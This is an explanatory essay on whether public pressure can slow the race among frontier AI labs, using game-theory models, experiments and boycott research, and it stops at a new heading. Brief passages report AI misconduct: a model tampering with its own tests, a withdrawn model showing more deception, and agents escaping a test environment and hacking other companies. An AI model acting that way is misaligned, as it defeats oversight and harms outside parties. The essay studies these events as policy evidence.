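# Can public pressure end the race between frontier AI labs?

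## What is the race between AI labs, and what would it mean for public pressure to resolve it?

Frontier AI labs are the companies that train the most capable general AI models. These models learn from large amounts of data to write text and code, answer expert questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. The best known labs are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Elon Musk's xAI (Grok), which some press reports now call SpaceXAI, and Meta, the owner of Facebook. Many people in and around these companies say that they are in a race. In such a race, each lab gains by moving faster than its rivals, even if all of them would prefer that everyone moved more slowly.

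In 2026, employees of AI labs joined the labs' critics in complaining that the race was too fast. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international framework that could slow development, arguing that no lab can risk slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. If they are right, appealing to one company's conscience will achieve little, and public pressure would have to change what all the labs stand to gain from speed.

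### What the labs compete for

Everything else in the race depends on capital. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the scientific evidence with an advisory panel of nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars in data, computing power and skilled labour. Since 2020, that cost has grown about three and a half times each year. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to list on the stock market at valuations in the trillions of dollars and had to keep offering better models to justify those prices. Goldman Sachs expected the industry to spend more than $7 trillion on expansion over five years. The labs have to earn that money back, which Mills took to mean outpacing competitors.

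Customers can leave a lab, and some move to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines, often more cheaply. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a September 2026 estimate by Mozilla that the best open-weight models trailed the leading closed American ones by just over four months. Many of these open-weight models come from Chinese developers. If those developers kept up their pace, an American lab that stopped improving its models for half a year would be competing with a free model as good as its own.

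Reporter.gr's *Η AI καλπάζει τρομακτικά γρήγορα*, a Greek article that draws on Reuters, describes the labs as competing to build the most capable model, to secure enough computing power to train the next one, and to list on the stock market before their rivals. Success in one race helps in the others, since each new capability helps to justify the next round of funding.

The labs also compete for people, hiring researchers from one another and from outside the industry. In *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, Hashim noted that three prominent economists had left academic jobs for Google DeepMind and the Anthropic Institute, and that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times the median salary of an American professor in comparable fields. Hashim worried mainly that the experts best placed to judge the companies from outside keep going to work for them.

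### What competition does to testing and release dates

A lab that delays a model for another month of testing may lose customers to a rival that tests less. Bengio and colleagues count this among the market failures that make AI risk hard to manage. Another is that much of the harm from a faulty or misused model falls on people other than its developer and buyers. They see a similar trade-off between countries, since a government has less reason to accept safety measures that slow its own companies if it expects other governments to go without them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a chapter of an AI safety textbook, says race dynamics make every other kind of AI risk more likely and more severe, because they push developers to deploy systems before testing them adequately.

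The 2026 release calendar fits this account. In July OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, and the next day Musk said that Grok 4.5 was also going public (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI launches most capable GPT model after delayed rollout*, 2026). Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. Two days later OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra and said that it surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models (Ruberry, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, 2026). OpenAI called Astra the world's most intelligent model, and Singh, in *OpenAI launches 'most intelligent' model, says it beat Anthropic*, described the launch as an attempt to regain the top position. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both launched new models on 22 September.

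Launches this close together show rivalry, but they do not prove that anyone cut a test short. Firms in many industries time their announcements around their rivals', and the release date of GPT-5.6 depended partly on the US government, which had asked OpenAI to delay it over security concerns. In December 2025, Fidji Simo, a senior OpenAI executive, confirmed that the company had issued an internal "red alert" about Google's progress but denied that the alert had sped up the release of new models, according to Vanguard's *OpenAI beefs up GPT models in AI race with Google* (2025).

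Anthropic disclosed in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the document that reports the model's test results, that its staff had used the model to debug the software that tested it, analyse the results and fix problems "under time pressure". A model with harmful aims could use such work to tamper with its own tests. Anthropic judged the risk small in this case, having found no sign of such aims, but warned that teams on compressed timelines may accept code changes they do not fully understand. It did not blame its rivals for the time pressure.

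David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's frontier launches, resigned in autumn 2026 and wrote in *The Atlantic* that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. The Standard's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* reports both statements. On 28 September, for example, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done badly on tests of whether it behaves as its developers intend and had shown more deception, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*. OpenAI released a different model, GPT-6.1 Sol, the next day.

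Governments can also cut testing short. According to ITPro, the UK government's AI Security Institute, which usually examines models before release, got no early access to the models that OpenAI and Anthropic launched on 22 September because the White House had asked both companies to let American authorities test them first. There is good evidence that labs work in a hurry, but the evidence that a rival caused any particular shortcut is much weaker and rests mostly on the labs' incentives.

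### Two models of the trap

Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what others choose, have two standard models for a situation like this one, and the models lead to different advice.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each lab does best by racing whatever the others do, though all would be better off if all held back. For example, two labs might each be deciding whether to spend an extra half-year on safety work. If the rival waits, a lab that presses on gains the lead. If the rival presses on, a lab that waits loses the market and does little to make the world safer, because the rival's model arrives anyway. Both labs therefore press on, and both end up worse off than if they had both waited. A promise to wait does not help by itself, since each lab would gain by breaking it. Axios applied this model to the AI race and added that a country that slowed alone would face the same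 kind of loss.

In an assurance game, a lab's best choice is to hold back if it is confident that the others will too. It would rather have everyone hold back than race ahead alone, and it races only because it fears being the only one to stop. Credible proof that the others have slowed would therefore be enough to make it slow as well.

In a prisoner's dilemma, outsiders have to change the labs' incentives by making speed less rewarding or restraint more rewarding. In an assurance game, they could succeed by helping the labs trust each other. Neither is easy. Reporter.gr describes deep distrust between Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, even though some staff at both companies want the two to agree on when and how to slow down.

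It is also hard to tell from outside which game the labs are playing. Altman has said that pacing, the labs' word for slowing the growth of capabilities without stopping it, is in everyone's interest. His statement doesn't settle the question, because an executive who sincerely wanted to slow down would say the same thing as one in a prisoner's dilemma who hoped the other labs would slow down.

### What counts as public pressure

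Public pressure means the costs or rewards that people outside a lab's management create for it. It takes several forms:

- Press coverage and public criticism can damage a lab's name with customers, recruits and officials. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, the posts drew more than 100 million views, according to Kim, in *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way*.
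- Protest, at a company's offices or at the site of a planned data centre, draws attention and can delay construction.
- In a boycott, customers stop buying or move to a competitor.
- Staff action includes petitions, refusals to do certain work, and resignations. Employees count as outsiders here because they do not decide the company's strategy.
- Shareholders can put resolutions to a vote, question directors or sell their shares.
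- Voters can elect politicians who will regulate the labs, or reject those who will not.

A corporate campaign combines several of these to press a specific demand on a named company, without waiting for a law. A government order is not itself public pressure, though voters may have brought it about. In June 2026, the US government used export controls to make Anthropic temporarily withdraw its two most advanced models. It acted on national security grounds, so the episode alone is not evidence of what a campaign can do.

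### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

Someone who claims that pressure on the AI labs has worked may have any of four results in mind:

1. One lab changes one practice.
2. All the labs adopt a practice.
3. The labs say that they would slow down together.
4. Development measurably slows, and no lab can profit by defecting, which here means speeding up while the others hold back.

Only the last resolves the race, because the labs could achieve each of the others while developing models as fast as before.

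OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra shows how limited a change at one lab can be. Customers got another model a day later, and competitors didn't have to do anything. OpenAI attributed the decision to its own tests, so the case isn't evidence of whether campaigners can influence a lab.

A practice that all the labs share may make their models safer without necessarily slowing anyone down. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated safety frameworks, which describe how a developer will manage risks as its models improve. The models kept improving. Shared practices can also break down. Lovely (2026) argued in *The AI Race Was Already Out of Control* that voluntary restraint had largely worked in one area, with companies avoiding training techniques that make models more capable but harder to understand. Then *The Information*, a technology news site, reported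 that OpenAI had used such a technique for Astra. If the report is correct, every other lab now has to choose between continuing to avoid these techniques and matching OpenAI's result.

It is easier for a lab to call for a joint slowdown than to slow down, and some critics suspect a commercial motive behind such calls. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly campaign group, told Tom's Hardware that many of the labs' safety views were "very genuinely held", but pointed out that the same companies face cheaper competitors and could gain from rules that hold those competitors back. Still, in an assurance game, a public statement gives the other labs a weak reason to expect restraint.

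A slower race is the hardest result to demonstrate. Release dates are a poor guide because labs use their newest models internally before releasing them to the public. Brinton calculated in *If it's not safe for the public* that Anthropic's internal models stayed about five points ahead of its public ones on a capability index between late February and late September 2026. A lab could therefore space out its releases without slowing its research. Tests are not keeping up with the models either. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that the capabilities that matter for AI research were getting harder to measure.

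Competition also leads labs to withhold some evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators extensive access so they could judge how much AI was speeding up its research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. A slowdown would face the same problem, because each lab would need proof that the others had slowed, and the best proof is information that no lab wants its rivals to have. If outsiders had no way to verify that a lab was doing what it promised, the lab could break its promise unnoticed.

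### Two opposed starting positions

One view is that labs respond to reputation, so the public can change their incentives. A lab needs customers who trust it, investors who expect it to stay out of trouble, and researchers who could work elsewhere. Robinson argued that both company culture and the rules are at fault, and that stronger incentives for safety would have to come from outside the companies. There is some sign that staff are open to persuasion. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety and has since given talks to current employees, told Mills that people in the companies keep asking themselves whether they should stop and whether they are "the good guys". The market failure that Bengio and colleagues describe also supports this view in principle, because if a lab doesn't bear the consequences of harm it may do to strangers, public anger is one way to make it bear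 some of them.

The opposing view is that no lab can slow down while a rival does not. Apologising, hiring evaluators and publishing more reports hurt a company far less than falling six months behind. Mills reported that critics believe the financial incentives to push ahead will always outweigh the case for caution. Kim described the race as a modern arms race in which no one wants to be the first to ease up. Competition with China strengthens the argument, because American labs and officials fear that slowing down alone would give the lead to developers whom American campaigners can hardly influence. Many of the people who might demand a slowdown would also lose money from it. By Axios' figures, roughly 40% of the stock market now depends on expectations about AI, and about a third of American wealth is in those shares.

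Both views accept that a campaign can win a concession from a single company, but they disagree about whether public pressure can slow the race as a whole. For the first view to be right, pressure would have to hurt a lab more than falling behind would, or affect enough labs at once that none of them falls behind. Defenders of the second view doubt that any campaign is large enough to hurt a lab that much or broad enough to affect that many labs.

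## When does outside pressure change what a racing lab should do?

A small example shows how much pressure it takes to change a lab's best choice. Two labs each choose to be Careful or Fast, and each gets a payoff that stands for everything it values, from profit to reputation to survival. Each lab gets 3 if both are careful and 2 if both go fast. If only one goes fast, it gets 4 and the careful one gets 0. Public pressure then takes *k* away from the payoff of any lab that goes fast, through lost customers, resignations, bad press or anything else the lab minds.

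| The lab chooses | Payoff if its rival is careful | Payoff if its rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 3 | 0 |
| Fast | 4 − *k* | 2 − *k* |

### How large the pressure has to be

Without pressure, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. A lab that goes fast gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival is careful, and 2 instead of 0 if its rival is also fast. Going fast remains the better choice in both cases as long as *k*, the amount pressure subtracts from a fast lab's payoff, is below 1. If *k* is 0.8, both labs still race and each gets 1.2 instead of 2, so the campaign lowers their payoffs without slowing either of them.

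When *k* is between 1 and 2, a lab's best choice depends on what its rival does. At *k* = 1.5, a fast lab gets 2.5 against a careful rival, which is less than the 3 it would get by being careful too. Against a fast rival it gets 0.5, which is more than the 0 it would get by being careful. Each lab wants to do whatever the other does, so the prisoner's dilemma has become an assurance game. A joint slowdown is stable if the labs can reach it, but both labs racing is stable too.

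Which of the two happens depends on trust. If a lab thinks its rival will be careful with probability *p*, being careful is worth 3*p* on average and going fast is worth 2*p* + 2 − *k*. Being careful is therefore better when *p* exceeds 2 − *k*. The lab has to be more than 90% sure that its rival will be careful at *k* = 1.1, 50% at 1.5, and only 10% at 1.9. More pressure can therefore make up for less trust, and vice versa. Above *k* = 2, a lab does better by being careful whatever its rival does.

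Fear of the technology can have the same effect as a penalty. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, modelled two states choosing whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of a catastrophe that ruins both. If the states think losing control would do little harm, both race, and if they think the harm would be great enough, both pause. In between, each may be willing to pause if it trusts the other to, or the leading state may pause while the weaker one races to catch up. Roussel and colleagues point out that states act on the danger they perceive. If the same holds for companies, convincing a lab's leaders that the danger is real is a second way to change their best choice, alongside penalising speed.

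### Uneven pressure and large prizes

Suppose only one lab faces a penalty of *k* = 2.5, perhaps because it sells to consumers and its rival doesn't. That lab holds back, since racing would now give it 1.5 against a careful rival and −0.5 against a fast one. Its rival still prefers to race and gets 4, while the targeted lab gets 0. The campaigners get what they demanded of the targeted lab, but its rival takes the lead. Weaker pressure on one lab achieves even less. At *k* = 1.5, the targeted lab would hold back only if its rival did. Its rival races, so the targeted lab does too and incurs the penalty.

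The outcome depends on the prize as well as the penalty. Suppose a fast lab facing a careful one gets 10 instead of 4, and both labs face a penalty of *k* = 3 for racing. Against a careful rival, a lab now gets 7 by racing and 3 by being careful. Against a fast rival, it gets −1 by racing and 0 by being careful. Each lab does better by doing the opposite of the other, so one races and one yields. Game theorists call this Chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a test of how AI models choose in such games, uses the prisoner's dilemma for capability races, Chicken for brinkmanship, and the Stag Hunt, a version of the assurance game, for the adoption of safe practices.

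With a prize of 10, both labs are careful only if pressure is above 7. Below that level, more trust doesn't help, because a lab gains the most from racing when it is certain its rival will hold back. In this example, the assurance range disappears once the prize exceeds 5. A lab faces a prize this large if it expects the winner to take the whole market or gain lasting power over its rivals.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, found a related effect in a model of firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. When the market exceeds a critical size, firms in the model race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

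### What outsiders can see

The public can punish racing only when it notices it. If outsiders notice racing 40% of the time, a penalty of 3 lowers a fast lab's payoff by 1.2 on average. That is just enough to create an assurance game, in which each lab does best to hold back if the other does too. Each lab would still have to be 80% sure that the other would hold back before doing so itself. At the same detection rate, the penalty would have to exceed 5 to make holding back the best choice whatever the other lab does.

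False accusations further weaken the incentive not to race. If the public also blames careful labs by mistake 20% of the time, those labs lose 0.6 on average. The difference between their loss and a racing lab's then shrinks to 0.6, which makes racing the best choice again.

*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) models companies that make safe or unsafe AI products and users who decide whether to adopt them. Some users follow a news outlet that judges a product correctly with probability *q*. If all users did, a safe company would win a customer with probability *q* and an unsafe one with probability 1 − *q*, so coverage would make safety worth an extra 2*q* − 1 times the value of a customer. That is 40% of a customer's value if the outlet is right 70% of the time, and nothing if it guesses at random. In the simulations,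 safe development collapsed when reporting was too unreliable, or when safety or good information was too expensive. The companies in this model don't race each other, so it shows how reputation can push a company toward safety, but not that it can end a race.

AI labs are hard to monitor. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. Outsiders can see a product launch, but they may never learn that a safety test was rushed.

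### Racing to the precipice

Real labs can also be careful to different degrees. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built an early formal model of an AI race in which each team chooses how much safety to give up. It rests on these assumptions:

- Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ.
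- Each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins.
- The winner's AI works with a probability equal to its safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster.
- A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival. At an enmity of 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

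Armstrong and colleagues then compared three cases that differ in what teams know about capabilities. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and μ = 2, their formulas give a disaster risk of 0% if neither team knows any team's capability, even its own; 33% if each team knows only its own; and 42% if each team knows both.

Knowledge of capabilities adds to the danger because teams can tell when the race is close. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by its enmity. A leader that is 0.2 ahead with an enmity of 1 therefore takes a fifth of full precautions and runs an 80% risk of disaster. If it didn't know its lead, it would have to choose one safety level for every situation it might be in. Ignorance is always safest in the model. Private knowledge is usually safer than public knowledge, but public knowledge can be safer when enmity is low and capability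 matters little.

Teams take fewer risks when there is less enmity between them. Halving the enmity cuts the 42% risk to 23%. Adding teams raises the risk in most cases. With five teams instead of two, the 42% risk becomes 67%, and the risk without any information rises from zero to 60%.

This model does not include public pressure, but it suggests that some kinds of publicity could backfire. Coverage that ranks the labs and celebrates small leads gives each lab the information that makes cutting corners tempting. However, this result depends on the simplifying assumption that each lab chooses its safety level once and cannot respond to what the others do.

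### Short races and long ones

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race that runs over many rounds. Safe teams pay for precautions and move at speed 1. Unsafe teams skip the precautions and move faster, say at 1.5, but risk a setback that wipes out their earnings. Some teams are always safe, some never are, and some start safe and then copy their rival's last move. Over time, teams imitate whichever strategy earns most.

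In a short race with a huge final prize, the result depends on where the risk of a setback falls relative to two thresholds, 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*), where *s* is the speed of an unsafe team. For a speed of 1.5, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, fear of a setback keeps the teams safe without outside pressure. Between 33% and 78%, the teams would all do better if they all developed safely, yet unsafe development spreads. Below 33%, they do better as a group by rushing, and Han and colleagues warn that regulation would do harm. But they measure social welfare by the teams' average payoff, and people outside the race who might suffer from an accident could reasonably want more safety than the teams do.

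In each round of the model, outsiders may also find out that a team is unsafe, and the team then loses that round's revenue, much as it would in a boycott. In a long race, where revenue along the way matters more than the final prize, exposure confines unsafe development to cases where the risk of a setback is low. In a short race, exposure has little effect because one round's revenue is tiny compared with the prize. Han and colleagues found the same even when an exposed team kept losing revenue in every later round. A boycott should therefore work better on a lab that expects decades of ordinary competition than on one that expects the race to be decided in a few years.

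### How people behave in such a race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a similar race for money. They recruited 471 participants through Prolific, an online platform for research studies, and paired them as rival companies. In each round, a player chose Safe and advanced one step, or Unsafe and advanced one and a half. If both chose Safe, they earned 1 point each, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one.

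The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split them. Only a winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The main analysis covered 338 participants from 172 pairs, after dropouts who had mostly run out of time or failed a comprehension test.

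Players chose Unsafe 56% of the time whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, although the researchers had predicted more Safe choices at 90%. In the 10% group, which the researchers added later, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time. That difference is hard to interpret because the 10% group had a different mix of nationalities, and the difference was no longer statistically significant once the analysis controlled for such characteristics. Players' general appetite for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, didn't predict their behaviour either.

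The rules help explain why a high maximum risk deterred so few people. With a 90% maximum and a race of average length, two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 points each, compared with about 7 if both always chose Unsafe. But a player who chose Unsafe once in nine rounds would win the whole prize against a rival who always chose Safe, while running only a 10% risk of a setback.

In the main analysis, the rival's previous move was the best predictor of whether a player would choose Unsafe. In the simpler versions of that analysis, the odds of a player choosing Unsafe more than doubled after the rival had chosen it. In the version the researchers had planned in advance, which allowed for differences between pairs, the link was weaker and fell just short of statistical significance. Players who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to choose it later.

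The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, players who were behind took more risks. The odds of choosing Unsafe were about a quarter lower for each step a player was ahead. This result was barely significant, and it lost significance when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. After a player's own Unsafe move, the pattern disappeared or reversed slightly. Fernández Domingos and Han call these analyses exploratory and say that they do not establish causes.

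When both players chose Unsafe, they also earned more per round than when both chose Safe, the reverse of the worked example. Some participants may therefore have just chosen the option that paid more. Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much of the risk-taking came from competition. Still, a heavier penalty changed little, while players seemed to respond to each other. If labs behave similarly, proof that a rival has slowed down might influence a lab more than additional pressure.

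### Many labs, repeated choices and uncertain danger

A two-player race leaves out much of what the labs face. With five labs, each has four rivals, and a single fast lab may leave the careful ones behind. At *k* = 1.5 in the worked example, a lab would still need to be 50% sure that none of its rivals is racing. If the rivals decide independently, it has to be 84% sure that each one isn't racing. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that dividing the same resources among more firms raises both the total speed and the risk of disaster.

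Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the race from the human experiment in groups of up to five. Adding players affected each model differently. Some models could recite the rules but lost track of the score, so these games are poor evidence about how companies would behave.

Labs also make this choice repeatedly and can respond to each other. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, modelled two firms that can change their speed at any moment while safety research advances at a steady, slower rate. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. If the risk is low, they race. If it is high, pacing is stable but racing at full speed is not. At intermediate levels of risk, both are stable, as in the assurance game.

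The boundaries depend on how steeply a firm's profit rises with its own capability (α), how steeply it falls with its rival's (β), and how fast safety advances as a fraction of the firms' top speed (*g*). Pacing becomes possible when the effective risk reaches (1 − *g*)(α − β), and racing stops being stable above (1 − *g*)α. Faster progress in safety research lowers both boundaries, making pacing easier to sustain.

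In one of the paper's examples from the middle range, a leading firm that slows down temporarily while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. That loss is enough to make it race, although both firms would be better off pacing together.

Secrecy makes pacing harder because a firm that speeds up in private can build a lead before its rival notices. In the middle range, pacing survives only if the delay in noticing is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator, an independent assessor who works inside a lab with access close to an employee's, could shorten that delay.

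This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information about rivals increases the danger, because in their model a team that learns how close its rival is can only adjust its own precautions. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond when a rival speeds up, and the prospect of that response deters them from speeding up in the first place.

Fudenberg and Koh also assume that both firms know how dangerous the technology is. Real labs have to guess, and they may guess differently or change their minds. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an online essay, lets readers enter their own estimates of the chance of catastrophe. Incidents can change such estimates. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies. According to Axios, Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally"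 and later said that AI development might have to be paced.

### Why a conditional promise costs little

A conditional pause commitment is a public promise to stop developing more capable models if the other major labs verifiably do the same. Campaigners have asked the labs for such promises, and Anthropic has come close to making one. In an essay quoted by Lawfare, a legal and policy site, the company said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too.

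A lab that promises to stop only if all its rivals stop avoids the worst result in the worked example, the 0 that a careful lab gets when its rival races. If its rivals keep racing, so does the lab, and it is no worse off than before. If they all stop, it gets 3 instead of the 2 it would get if they all raced. It gives up only the chance to race past rivals that have already stopped, and in a prisoner's dilemma they would not have stopped on their own. Because the lab gives up so little, its promise is weak evidence of good intentions. A lab that expects the condition never to be met can sign without meaning to stop.

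Such a promise can still change the outcome when *k* is between 1 and 2, because it may make the other labs confident enough to hold back. At *k* = 1.5, a lab that had thought its rival 40% likely to be careful would switch to holding back if the promise raised its estimate to 60%.

A promise by both labs to stop can also reduce the pressure needed. To make a lab hold back while its rival races, the public has to impose a penalty above 2. Once both labs have promised and stopped, a lab that breaks its promise gets 4 instead of 3, so a penalty just above 1 is enough to deter it. If outsiders catch only 40% of violations, the penalty has to exceed 2.5 with the promise, compared with 5 without it. The public may also agree more easily that a lab has broken a promise than that it is moving recklessly. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022),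 a review, describes a model in which sanctions tied to voluntary commitments greatly reduced unsafe development, without the over-regulation that came from punishing every unsafe team.

The labs could also enforce a joint pause themselves. In Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, each firm can pace as long as its rival does and race forever if the rival starts racing. The threat is credible because racing is a firm's best response to a rival that races.

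A conditional promise is much less effective when the prize is very large. If overtaking a lab that has stopped is worth 10, only a penalty above 7 keeps the promise in force. The promise also depends on verification, since a lab that doubts its rivals' claims can say that the condition has not been met. If the condition covers every major lab, any one of them can block the pause by refusing to join, including a lab that campaigners can't influence.

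Staff could make the same kind of promise to each other. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes that researchers at the labs pledge to walk out together once an agreed condition is met, so that nobody has to give up a job alone. The plan begins with a survey of what would lead researchers to act on their concerns. Campaigners could learn from the results what holds staff back, even if the walkout never happens.

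## How does public pressure reach a lab's decisions?

Campaigners can seldom put much pressure on an AI lab by themselves. They have to persuade people the lab depends on, such as its customers, staff and investors, and most of those people also have reasons to want the lab to move faster.

In *Going Head to Head* (2003), the Stanford economist David Baron used the term "private politics" for contests in which an activist tries to force a company to change its practices without relying on lawmakers or law enforcement. In his theory, set out in *Private Politics, Corporate Social Responsibility, and Integrated Strategy* (2001), activists have influence because the public might support them. A company may give in to the threat of that support, but it may also change out of altruism or because the change is profitable anyway. A concession that follows a campaign therefore doesn't prove that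 the campaign caused it.

Baron suspected that most boycotts fail and that people mainly remember the ones that worked. But he compared private politics to the presidential veto. Presidents veto few bills, yet Congress writes its bills with the veto in mind. Many companies likewise change their policies early to avoid becoming targets, and a count of successful campaigns misses those changes.

### Customers and business buyers

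Customers can hurt a company within weeks. In April 1995, Greenpeace activists occupied the Brent Spar, an oil storage platform that Shell planned to dump at sea, and brought nine journalists with them. German drivers began to boycott Shell. By Baron's account, sales at its German petrol stations fell by 20% to 30%, and by up to 40% in some areas. Shell abandoned the plan in June. Drivers could switch to another brand at almost no extra cost. Baron thought this made a company a good target, as did selling to consumers and doing visible harm to outsiders.

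Consumer chatbots fit this description quite well, since a subscriber can cancel one subscription and start another within minutes. Baron thought that companies that sell to businesses were less vulnerable, but business buyers do react to controversy. Before listing on the stock market in November 2026, Anthropic had to publish a prospectus describing the risks to its business. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that Anthropic had warned that customers might delay purchases, go elsewhere or demand extra contractual protection because of its dispute with the Pentagon.

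That dispute also shows that customers can punish a lab for restraint. Anthropic had refused to let the government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump responded in February by announcing a ban on Anthropic's products across the federal government, as Nolan recounted.

Most customers care more about how good a model is than about a boycott. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, partly attributed Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 to models that compared poorly with OpenAI's. Because Anthropic charges largely by use, customers can spend less without cancelling. To change a lab's decisions, a boycott would have to cost it more than it already loses whenever a rival has a better model.

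### What boycotts cost, and how often they work

In *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (2011), the sociologist Brayden King studied 133 American boycotts from 1990 to 2005, all reported in at least one of five national newspapers. He could analyse 177 of their 189 corporate targets. Over the day a boycott was announced and the day after, the average target's share price did 0.46% worse than its past performance and the wider market would have predicted.

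Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, according to Nolan's *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026), so a fall of that size would have erased some $8 billion. Over the next nine days, the company's value fell towards $1 trillion. Investors and managers would not easily notice the effect of a boycott among swings this large.

In King's data, each new day of press coverage did a company about 0.7 percentage points more damage for every article that had already appeared. Few campaigns lasted long enough to benefit from this. In the six months after the announcement, the average target attracted fewer than one further article, and none attracted more than six.

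King (2021) reported in *Do Social Movements Improve Corporate Behaviors?* that about a quarter of boycotts that receive national coverage win a concession. A separate study of 210 boycotts found a success rate of about 22%, according to Kellogg Insight, a business school's research magazine. In *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008), King argued that boycotts threaten companies indirectly, through the media. Companies conceded most often when coverage was heavy, and coverage had a stronger effect if their reputation had recently declined. Lost sales mattered less, according to the presenter of a Kellogg Insight podcast about King's research, so Shell's case is unusual.

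These success rates are a poor guide to whether a lab would agree to slow down. King's samples leave out boycotts that the national press ignored, and those probably failed more often. The demands were also fairly cheap to meet. Toyota withdrew an advertisement and promised to spend more with minority-owned businesses, and Disney promoted eight Latino executives. Neither company risked losing its market to a competitor by agreeing.

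Companies often respond to public pressure with gestures as well as concessions. According to King's 2021 summary, boycotted companies go on to do more socially responsible activity, which is the subject of McDonnell and King's *Keeping Up Appearances*. In the Kellogg Insight study, the share of companies with a social responsibility committee rose from about 13% to 28% between 1993 and 2009, and the share publishing a social responsibility report rose from almost none to about 26%. AI labs could similarly set up safety committees and publish reports without delaying a model.

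### Journalists and whistleblowers

Journalists can damage a lab's reputation within a day, and a lab with a good reputation has more to lose. In King's study, companies near the top of *Fortune* magazine's list of admired companies attracted 4.4 times as much further coverage of a boycott as unranked companies. The highly ranked companies' share prices held up better at first, perhaps because investors trusted them.

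BP presented itself as the environmentally responsible oil company, and a Greenpeace campaigner quoted by Baron said that this green brand had given activists the impetus to hold the company to its implicit promises. BP later left a lobbying group that wanted to open an Alaskan wildlife refuge to drilling. Anthropic has similarly presented itself as the most responsible lab. Journalists can hold it to its own statements, whereas a lab that promises less gives them fewer commitments to cite. Racing may therefore do the most reputational damage to the lab that has promised the most care.

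Whistleblowers matter because much of the race happens out of sight. In the two-lab example, a penalty of 3 averaged only 1.2 when outsiders noticed racing 40% of the time. If insiders' disclosures raised detection to 80%, the average would be 2.4, and a lab would do better to be careful whatever its rival did. No outside campaigner could double the penalty so easily. But an insider who speaks out may have to give up a career and a good deal of money.

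Public attention also fades. King suggested to the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research that with so many companies facing boycotts, a targeted company might do better to "wait it out". While it waits, a lab can release a new model and give journalists something else to write about.

### Disruptive protest and the radical flank

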